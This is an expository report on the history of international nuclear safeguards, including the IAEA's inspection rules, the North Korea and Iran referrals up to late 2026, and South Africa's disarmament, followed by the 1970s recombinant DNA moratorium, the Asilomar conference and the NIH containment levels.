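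In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a fuel factory at Tokai, Japan, and the operator spent years recovering most of it. In 2003 the Japanese government reported a gap of 206 kg over 25 years at the nearby reprocessing plant, then reduced the figure to 59 kg after recalculating. The IAEA did not conclude that Japan had diverted anything. But even the smaller gap came to seven significant quantities, although Japan cooperated with inspectors and had every reason to want to account for its plutonium.

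### From single plants to whole countries

The agency's first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors and the material in them. In 1965 a document called INFCIRC/66 replaced them and covered reactors of any size. The agency extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. Inspectors could check whatever each agreement listed, such as an imported reactor and the plutonium it produced. They had no right to inspect a plant next door that the government had built itself. India, Pakistan and Israel still have agreements of this type.

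The NPT required wider rules, which the Board of Governors approved in 1971 as INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements. The text has two gaps. The full accounting rules apply only once uranium is pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment, so they exclude mines and ore-processing plants. A government can also withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine propulsion, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

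The bigger weakness was how the agency applied the rules. A comprehensive agreement legally covered material that a government had failed to declare, but inspectors spent their time confirming what it had declared. Governments did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so they could legally build most of it without telling the agency. The agency could request a special inspection at an undeclared site, but it needed a reason to suspect that particular place, and it had never used this power to enter such a site.

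Iraq exposed this weakness. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they checked a modest stock of reactor fuel and found it all accounted for. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter, and were building production plants elsewhere. They had revived electromagnetic separation, a method from the American wartime bomb programme that most experts considered obsolete.

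After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to accept much more intrusive inspections. Particles on the clothing of foreigners Iraq had held at Tuwaitha had already suggested that it was secretly enriching uranium. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Further searches revealed a programme that had employed thousands of people.

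Iraq also showed that declared material could be at risk. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, hoping to make one bomb. Inspectors visited only about every six months, so the work might have gone a long way before they noticed, but wartime bombing interrupted it.

### The Additional Protocol

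The agency first used powers it already had. In 1992 the Board asked governments to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. The following year the agency began Programme 93+2, a review of how inspectors could check that a declaration was complete as well as correct. Some of the measures, including environmental sampling at declared plants, needed no new treaty. For those that did, the Board approved a model agreement in May 1997, INFCIRC/540, known as the Additional Protocol.

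A government that accepts the Additional Protocol must report on its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also take samples at other locations. The government may hide trade secrets or information useful to bomb-makers, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

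Some activities are still hard to find. Weapon design and computer simulation require little or no nuclear material. A small hidden enrichment plant may give off few traces, so inspectors need a clue about where to look, often from satellite images or another country's intelligence service. The agency cannot sample air and soil across whole regions until its Board approves the method. Most importantly, the Protocol is voluntary, and the five recognised weapon states can choose which of its measures to accept.

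In a paper on safeguards culture for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes since 1991 the most significant in the system's history. They conclude that the changes altered the whole approach to verification and made it much more effective. Inspectors now examine a country's nuclear industry as a whole, looking for ways it could obtain bomb material, and adjust their visits accordingly. A country that the agency considers free of hidden activities may have fewer inspections at some of its declared plants.

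*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded* argued that the agency should not pursue the new approach at the expense of better accounting at declared plants. The two aims compete for the same staff. Iraq is a good reason to look beyond declared sites, but its plan to seize inspected reactor fuel is an equally good reason to keep counting the material at those sites.

### The yearly conclusion and the workload

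Each year the agency sums up its findings for every country with a safeguards agreement. Its most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The agency can draw this conclusion only if the country has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and if it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work. Without a Protocol, it can conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities. The agency first drew the broader conclusion for a country in 1999.

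Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025) gives the results for 2024. Comprehensive agreements were in force in 182 countries, 137 of which also had an Additional Protocol. The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137, including Morocco for the first time. For another 61, it had not finished assessing whether there was undeclared material and could confirm only that declared material remained in peaceful use. More than half of the countries with comprehensive agreements therefore lacked the broader conclusion, which the post-Iraq reforms were designed to make possible. This does not mean that the agency suspected them, and many had almost no nuclear industry.

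Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual procedures. Under the original 1974 version, they did not have to submit an initial list or admit inspectors. The Board recognised this as a weakness in 2005 and offered a stricter text, but some governments never adopted it. The IAEA told its 2025 General Conference that it could no longer draw any conclusion about those countries.

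In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear plants and other locations. In the early 2020s, its safeguards department had more than 800 staff, a regular budget of roughly €150 million a year, over a thousand cameras in operation and more than 20,000 seals in use. Massimo Aparo, the head of the department, said in NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* that the amount of material and the number of plants under safeguards were still growing.

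## What happens when a state refuses inspection

IAEA inspectors cannot force their way into a plant. If a government refuses them entry, breaks the seals or stops answering letters, they can only report it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, and diplomats then decide what to do.

### From a doubt to a sanction

A case usually starts with evidence that doesn't match what a government has declared, such as uranium particles at a place where it declared no nuclear work. Inspectors ask for an explanation, sometimes for years. If the answers don't satisfy them, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, which decides by majority vote whether the country has broken its safeguards agreement, a breach the agency calls non-compliance. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, the Board then tells the country to remedy the breach and "shall report" it to all member states, the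 UN Security Council and the General Assembly. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the Board still has considerable freedom to decide what counts as a reportable breach and how long to wait before reporting it.

Under Article 19 of the standard comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report a country if the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to a forbidden use. The Board does not need evidence of diversion. It is enough that inspectors lack the information or access to check where the material is. If the Board needed such evidence, a government could protect itself by keeping inspectors out.

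The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off the agency's technical help, ask for the return of material supplied through the agency and suspend a country's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Sanctions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members, which are also the NPT's recognised weapon states, can veto them.

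The Board has found six countries in non-compliance since 1991.

| Country | Finding | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Was already disarming Iraq after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | Nothing; a new government had itself brought the old breach to light |
| North Korea | 1993 | Asked it to stay in the NPT; imposed nuclear sanctions only after its 2006 test |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its weapons programme |
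| Iran | 2005 and 2025 | Imposed sanctions from December 2006; no new measures by late November 2026 |
| Syria | 2011 | Passed no resolution on the matter |

Romania and Libya had already decided to cooperate when the IAEA Board referred their cases to the UN Security Council. Among the governments that resisted, only Iran faced Council sanctions as a fairly direct result of a referral.

### North Korea

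North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said its scientists had separated from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear centre to check this. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample indicates when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had evidently made more plutonium than it admitted, but inspectors could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

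American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from this work. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and on 12 March gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council's resolution in May only called on North Korea to reconsider, and China, which opposed sanctions, abstained. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, one day before it would have taken effect.

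In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors set aside the rods they wanted to measure. This destroyed much of the remaining evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The US government considered bombing Yongbyon, but former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and helped reopen negotiations. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its reactor and its plutonium-separation plant, with IAEA inspectors watching, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. It did not have to account for its past plutonium production until construction of the new reactors was well advanced, and construction never got that far.

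The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras in December and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. Many governments rejected this argument, and the treaty's members have never formally settled North Korea's status. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, but the Council took no action. North Korea tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later, the Council voted unanimously for sanctions. North Korea has tested five more bombs since.

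Inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration within months from traces of material, but they could do little more without access. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and the United States and South Korea feared a war in which North Korean artillery could shell Seoul. The Agreed Framework did more to limit North Korea's plutonium production than either referral to the UN Security Council, though it did not stop its enrichment work.

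### Iran's first referral and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Under the reporting rule Iran then followed, it did not yet have to declare Natanz, because no nuclear material was due there within 180 days. But inspectors found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing to report imported uranium and experiments with it. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment while they negotiated, which delayed a referral to the UN Security Council.

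*IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026), published by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, describes the international response to Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and decided to report it to the Security Council in February 2006. In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment. In December it restricted sensitive nuclear trade and froze assets, and it extended these sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010. The United States added its own sanctions, which cut Iran off from much of its foreign trade.

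This time the procedure had worked as the Statute's drafters intended, with Russian and Chinese votes, but Iran kept enriching. By 2013 it had installed roughly 19,000 centrifuges. In a 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep a much smaller stock and allow closer inspection, and the UN suspended its sanctions. It is hard to say whether the sanctions led Iran to agree. They gave it something to gain from a deal, but the other governments also dropped their demand that it stop enriching altogether.

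The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits before President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and in April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several locations. It did not concern the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Iran had declared and inspectors had been checking. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June.

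### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency calculated the rest from plant records. At 60 per cent enrichment, the full amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as a significant quantity, its threshold for a possible bomb, so the full amount is about 10.6 significant quantities and the verified part about 10.4.

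Iran also had about 6,000 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent, roughly four significant quantities at most. This uranium is much further from use in a weapon. Enrichment becomes easier as the share of uranium-235 rises, because there is much less uranium-238 left to remove. By the usual measure of separation effort, about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent is already done at 60 per cent. Iran would still need a working enrichment plant to reach 90 per cent, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged its three known plants.

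Inspectors have never seen the fourth plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying in November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had also stored uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In early 2026, the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance there in commercial satellite images. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium is still at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

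None of this shows that Iran has diverted anything. The uranium may be under rubble, Iran may have moved it to protect it from further strikes, or Iran may be using it in secret. In November 2026 the agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", Hürriyet Daily News reported. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, says the agency has never reported the diversion of even one gram. Both statements can be true, but Najafi's is less reassuring than it sounds because inspectors have been unable to check the uranium since the strikes. The agency traditionally aimed to detect the loss of such material within a month, but 17 months had passed since the strikes when its Board met in November.

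### Two accounts of the lost access

The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all the declared plants, including the bombed ones. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board asked in a resolution for regular reports on Iran's uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war. Inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr power station.

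In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) blamed the attackers for the loss of access. He told the Board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible" and that the agency had left for the same reason. He argued that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not carry them out during a war, citing Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover obligations that become impossible to perform and fundamental changes of circumstances. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* reports that in November he refused to hand over detailed information about sites while other countries were bombing them. He also complained that the Board had condemned Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 but not the much larger attacks on Iran.

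The United States, Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK Government, 2026). They accepted that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said that no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors out of the damaged plants, that the agency was ready to return at short notice, and that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. They also pointed out that Iran had refused to answer questions about its earlier undeclared work, a refusal the strikes do not explain.

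Iran's case for refusing inspection is strongest at the bombed plants. Telling inspectors where its remaining uranium is might also reveal the location to the air forces that bombed the plants, much as Soviet officials feared in 1946 that inspection would help the Americans choose targets. One of the four governments promising that inspectors would be safe had also done some of the bombing. But the IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not hit, three of them at Bushehr. Damage cannot explain why inspectors were unable to visit the other ten in 2026, though fear of new attacks might.

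Iranian officials have also set conditions that have little to do with safety. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections of attacked or threatened sites until it condemned the strikes (Republic World, *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). These conditions suggest that Iran is also using access to bargain.

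### How far the second referral got

After the finding of June 2025, the Board waited 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council. The four Western governments said the Board had been patient to give Iran more chances to comply. On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to three, with ten abstentions, to demand an account of the uranium, according to News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026). On 9 September it voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran. Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral.

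The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suspended earlier UN sanctions but let them return without the risk of a veto. If a member of the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto continued relief. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and they say the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China say that the move was invalid and that the sanctions expired permanently that October.

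Snapback could restore the sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China help enforce them. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the two countries had rejected all eight candidates for a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. The sanctions committee had no chair and could not work. On 17 September 2026, eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Russia had ended the UN's expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea the same way in March 2024. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) notes that Western governments could set up their own monitoring team instead, as they and their allies did for North Korea. Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China are unlikely to accept it as impartial.

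The Council met to discuss Iran on 27 October. News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that Russia and China opposed putting the subject on the agenda and lost by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The motion on the expert panel had failed with the same count, but the veto does not apply to procedural questions such as the agenda. The director general, Rafael Grossi, could therefore address the Council, even though it was unlikely to act on what he told it.

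Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which researches armed conflict, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). That is a fair forecast of the Council's response, but the Board had a legal duty to report Iran, and ignoring that duty indefinitely would have shown other governments that a finding of non-compliance has no consequences. In November, Grossi instead proposed small technical steps that would let inspectors return gradually. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments again accused Iran of "stonewalling" at that month's Board meeting.

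### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had not joined the NPT, so its programme did not violate the treaty. By the end of the 1980s it had six bombs and parts of a seventh, all using highly enriched uranium from its own plant. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after taking office in 1989. Workers took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium, and South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991.

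South Africa declared its stock of uranium but did not say that some had come from bombs. To check whether the declaration was complete, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had to work out how much the enrichment plant had produced over more than a decade. Their first estimates did not match the declaration. South Africa gave them old operating records and let them visit places that were not on its list. In March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs, and the agency added weapons specialists to its team. The agency eventually reported no sign that the declaration was incomplete or that the weapons programme had continued.

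North Korea and South Africa both gave inspectors inconsistent figures for past production. The measurements were difficult in both countries, but only South Africa's government wanted the inspectors to succeed. It opened its records, and the agency resolved the matter in about two years. North Korea did not open its records, and a similar question there remains unresolved more than thirty years later.

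President F. W. de Klerk said South Africa no longer needed a nuclear deterrent after Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War wound down. He also wanted to end the country's isolation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors had little to do with the decision to disarm, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave him a recognised way to prove that the bombs were gone and to return to normal nuclear trade.

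### How much proliferation did the treaty prevent?

Kennedy warned of 15 to 25 nuclear countries and today there are nine, but the whole difference cannot be credited to the treaty. He gave the figure in March 1963 while arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had good reason to describe the alternative as alarming. At the same press conference, he said he feared this growth "unless we are successful" in controlling the weapons.

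Statistical studies compare members of the NPT with non-members. The main difficulty is that a government with no interest in the bomb loses little by joining, so members could have fewer weapons programmes even if the treaty had never changed a government's decision. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used countries' records of joining or staying out of treaties to estimate how willing each was to make such commitments. After accounting for this estimate and other influences on proliferation, they found that NPT members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

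This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a country's general attitude to treaties may not reveal much about its secret plans for a bomb. Iraq and Libya were members of the treaty while they worked on weapons. Fewer than twenty countries have ever seriously tried to build a bomb, so a few cases can change a result. *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, 2007) also found that members were less likely to start programmes, but found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (Mark Bell, 2016) tested many factors from earlier studies and found that most did not hold up well across statistical methods or help much in predicting which countries would seek the bomb.

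American alliances are one rival explanation. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that countries were less likely to seek nuclear weapons if a nuclear power had promised to protect them. The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection. Gene Gerzhoy argued in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions partly because American leaders suggested that they might otherwise withdraw their troops.

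*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by Nicholas Miller, makes a similar case for economic pressure. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries that sought sensitive nuclear technology. Miller argues that governments dependent on the United States mostly decided not to start weapons programmes after that. Those that went ahead had little to lose, so sanctions look ineffective if judged only by the cases in which they were imposed. The same caution applies to the Board's referrals. North Korea and Iran show what happens after deterrence has failed, but not how many governments never tried because they expected inspectors to catch them.

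Building a bomb is also difficult. Jacques Hymans wrote in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that all seven countries that began a dedicated weapons project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Hymans attributes the slowdown to political leaders who interfered with their scientists and ran the projects badly, rather than to the NPT, which took effect in 1970. The treaty may still have contributed by forcing some programmes to work in secret and buy parts on the black market, which would slow down even a well-run project.

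South Korea shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In the early 1970s its government started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a plutonium-separation plant from France. The United States threatened South Korea's financing and the two countries' wider security relationship, and Canada pressed it to ratify the NPT before completing a reactor sale. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant the next year. A statistical study would count it as a country that joined the treaty and did not build a bomb, but American and Canadian pressure accounts for much of that result, including the decision to join. The treaty still gave the two governments a specific commitment to demand from South Korea, and inspectors could then check whether it was keeping that commitment.

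## How biologists paused their own experiments and graded the risks

The biologists who first restricted recombinant DNA research acted before it had harmed anyone, whereas governments began to negotiate over nuclear weapons only after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. No treaty, law or inspector required the biologists to act, and they did not know whether the danger they were guarding against existed.

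### The tumour virus experiment

Bacteria make proteins called restriction enzymes, each of which cuts DNA at a particular short sequence. Many of these enzymes leave a short single strand at each cut end, and two such ends stick together whichever organisms the DNA came from. A researcher can therefore join a piece of foreign DNA to a vector, a carrier molecule that a bacterium will copy. The usual vector is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the bacterium's chromosome. A bacterium containing the plasmid copies the foreign DNA whenever it divides, and overnight one cell can produce billions of descendants that carry it. Biologists call this cloning a gene. Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, suggested in 1969 that bacteria could make human hormones this way.

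Berg wanted to clone the genes of SV40 to find out how the virus causes tumours. Janet Mertz, the graduate student who was going to do the work, described the plan to a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State in the summer of 1971 (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Robert Pollack, who taught the class, feared that gut bacteria might spread a tumour gene, and telephoned Berg to urge him to stop. Mertz had not seriously considered this risk, and she gave up the project. Berg saw no real danger at first, but talks with other colleagues helped change his mind.

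The technique soon became much easier. In 1972, Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, discovered that a common restriction enzyme left sticky ends, so researchers no longer had to add them in a series of difficult steps. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for a research institute concerned with AI risk, quotes Berg as saying the work "could literally be a high school science experiment".

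In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, described the easier method at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small specialist meeting. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to combine antibiotic resistance genes in bacteria. Some of the audience immediately raised possible hazards. The next morning the participants voted overwhelmingly to send a letter asking the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and by a smaller majority to publish the letter in *Science*. That summer another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog genes into *E. coli*, which showed that bacteria could copy animal DNA.

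### What the Berg letter asked for

The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Scientists had been writing to ask for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled being "really shocked."

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published the committee's appeal in *Science* on 26 July. The eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

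- giving bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or for toxins, or creating combinations of resistance that did not already exist in nature;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

The committee said scientists should weigh experiments like Morrow's carefully, because animal DNA often contains sequences similar to those of tumour viruses, but it did not ask anyone to stop them. Grace reports that the committee kept the list short partly so that more colleagues would accept it.

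The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, which the NIH did that October, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It acknowledged that the pause was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and would delay or perhaps end some worthwhile research.

### Four days at Asilomar

The international meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Without the journalists the total is 134, close to the figure of about 140 that histories often give. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) gives 52 foreign scientists, from 15 countries, and also lists four lawyers.

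The organisers invited people who were doing or planning such experiments, along with experts who could help judge the hazards. Working groups had prepared papers on plasmids and gut bacteria, on animal viruses, and on DNA from animals and other complex organisms. In their free time, some participants held workshops to design bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, an idea that became central to the outcome.

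Many participants disagreed about how large the risks were. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research injured someone. Grace found that attendees widely credited this session with frightening the audience into agreeing on rules. The organisers drafted a statement that night. They did not expect agreement, so they had hoped to present it as their own without a vote, but the participants insisted on voting. In a show of hands, a large majority supported going ahead with most of the research under safeguards. Watson, who by then regretted signing the 1974 letter, voted against the statement, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

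### Matching containment to the estimated risk

*Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended, on the problem the meeting faced: how could anyone find out whether the experiments were dangerous "without experimenting…without taking a minimum of risk"? A permanent ban would have left scientists as ignorant of the dangers as they were in 1974, and with no rules at all they would have learned about any hazard by exposing people to it.

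*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that scientists make containment part of the design of every experiment and match its strictness to the estimated risk. The precautions would start strict and change as people learned more. Participants could therefore disagree about how dangerous the work was and still agree on a procedure.

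The statement sorted experiments into four levels of risk. Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature was minimal risk and required only the ordinary rules of a clinical laboratory. Putting purified genes with a known, harmless function, such as those Morrow took from frogs, into existing vectors was low risk. Experiments with whole tumour viruses were moderate risk and could use only bacteria and vectors shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. Experiments were high risk if the organisms might cause severe disease or ecological damage. A few experiments had to wait, including cloning genes from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

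These placements were educated guesses. According to the statement, risk estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and biologists knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab.

### P levels and EK levels

The NIH Guidelines, issued in June 1976, used separate scales for physical and biological containment. Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise both the Gordon conference letter and Asilomar, explained the scheme to other researchers in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977). The physical levels run from P1 to P4, and the biological levels for *E. coli* run from EK1 to EK3. All three EK levels use K12, a laboratory strain that does not normally settle in the human gut.

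| Level | What the 1976 Guidelines required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that throws fine droplets into the air |
| P3 | Stricter limits on access, and air pressure below that of the rest of the building, so that air flows in rather than out |
| P4 | An isolated unit with airlocks, showers, sealed cabinets, and treatment of all air and waste |
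| EK1 | Ordinary K12 with vectors that rarely spread to other bacteria |
| EK2 | K12 or vectors with added genetic weaknesses; in laboratory tests, no more than one in 100 million may survive outside special conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Every permitted experiment had both a P level and an EK level. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat gene for insulin, which required P3 and EK2. Mammalian DNA was near the top of the scale because it was thought more likely to hide viruses that could infect people. Berg's abandoned experiment with SV40 would have needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so P4 was the only option, and hardly any university had a P4 laboratory. The NIH had made the experiment considerably harder to do than the Asilomar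 statement proposed.

The Guidelines also banned some experiments, such as cloning the gene for botulinum toxin or releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. Singer acknowledged that P4 and a weakened strain might well be enough to contain the most dangerous organisms, but the NIH banned those experiments because of what could happen if containment failed.

### Why weakened bacteria still needed walls

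The first approved EK2 strain, χ1776, needed a nutrient that is scarce in the human gut, and bile salts killed it. But bacteria grow in such large numbers that even a very low survival rate can leave many alive. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion cells. If one in 100 million survives outside the laboratory, the number of survivors is:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10,000

Ten thousand bacteria could start a new population if they found somewhere to grow. Physical barriers reduce the number that get out. Suppose that cabinets, filters and disinfectant let one cell in a million escape. A million cells would then leave the room for each litre of culture, and at the EK2 survival rate, on average one cell would survive for every hundred litres.

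This calculation treats the two barriers as independent. The NIH required both so that each could make up for a failure of the other. Dropping a flask in a corridor removes the physical barrier and leaves only the weakness of the bacteria, while using the wrong strain leaves only the physical barrier. A small accident is much less worrying. Singer wrote that a typical one might involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria, and the chance that even one of 1,000 EK2 cells would survive is about one in 100,000.

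The weakened strains later proved hardier than their designers had believed, according to Grace. She also points out that containment is worth much less against a catastrophe than against a minor illness. If a laboratory leaks once a month, new precautions that halve the chance of a leak will halve the number of stomach aches caused by a mild organism. But if a single leak would destroy civilisation, the same precautions only delay the disaster by about a month.

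### Why the pause held

The pause lasted seven months, from the letter to the end of the Asilomar meeting. It had no legal force and many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed". Grace reaches the same conclusion, based partly on Berg's own account. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim means only that no violation came to light. That is still fairly good evidence that scientists complied, because the field was small and a successful experiment was worth little to a scientist who couldn't publish it.

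The field's small size probably helped. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that voluntary agreement was easier because there were so few people to persuade. The most important of them, the inventors of the easier method, had already signed. Many other laboratories still had to ask Berg or Cohen for plasmids, so it was difficult to start a forbidden experiment without a leading scientist hearing of it.

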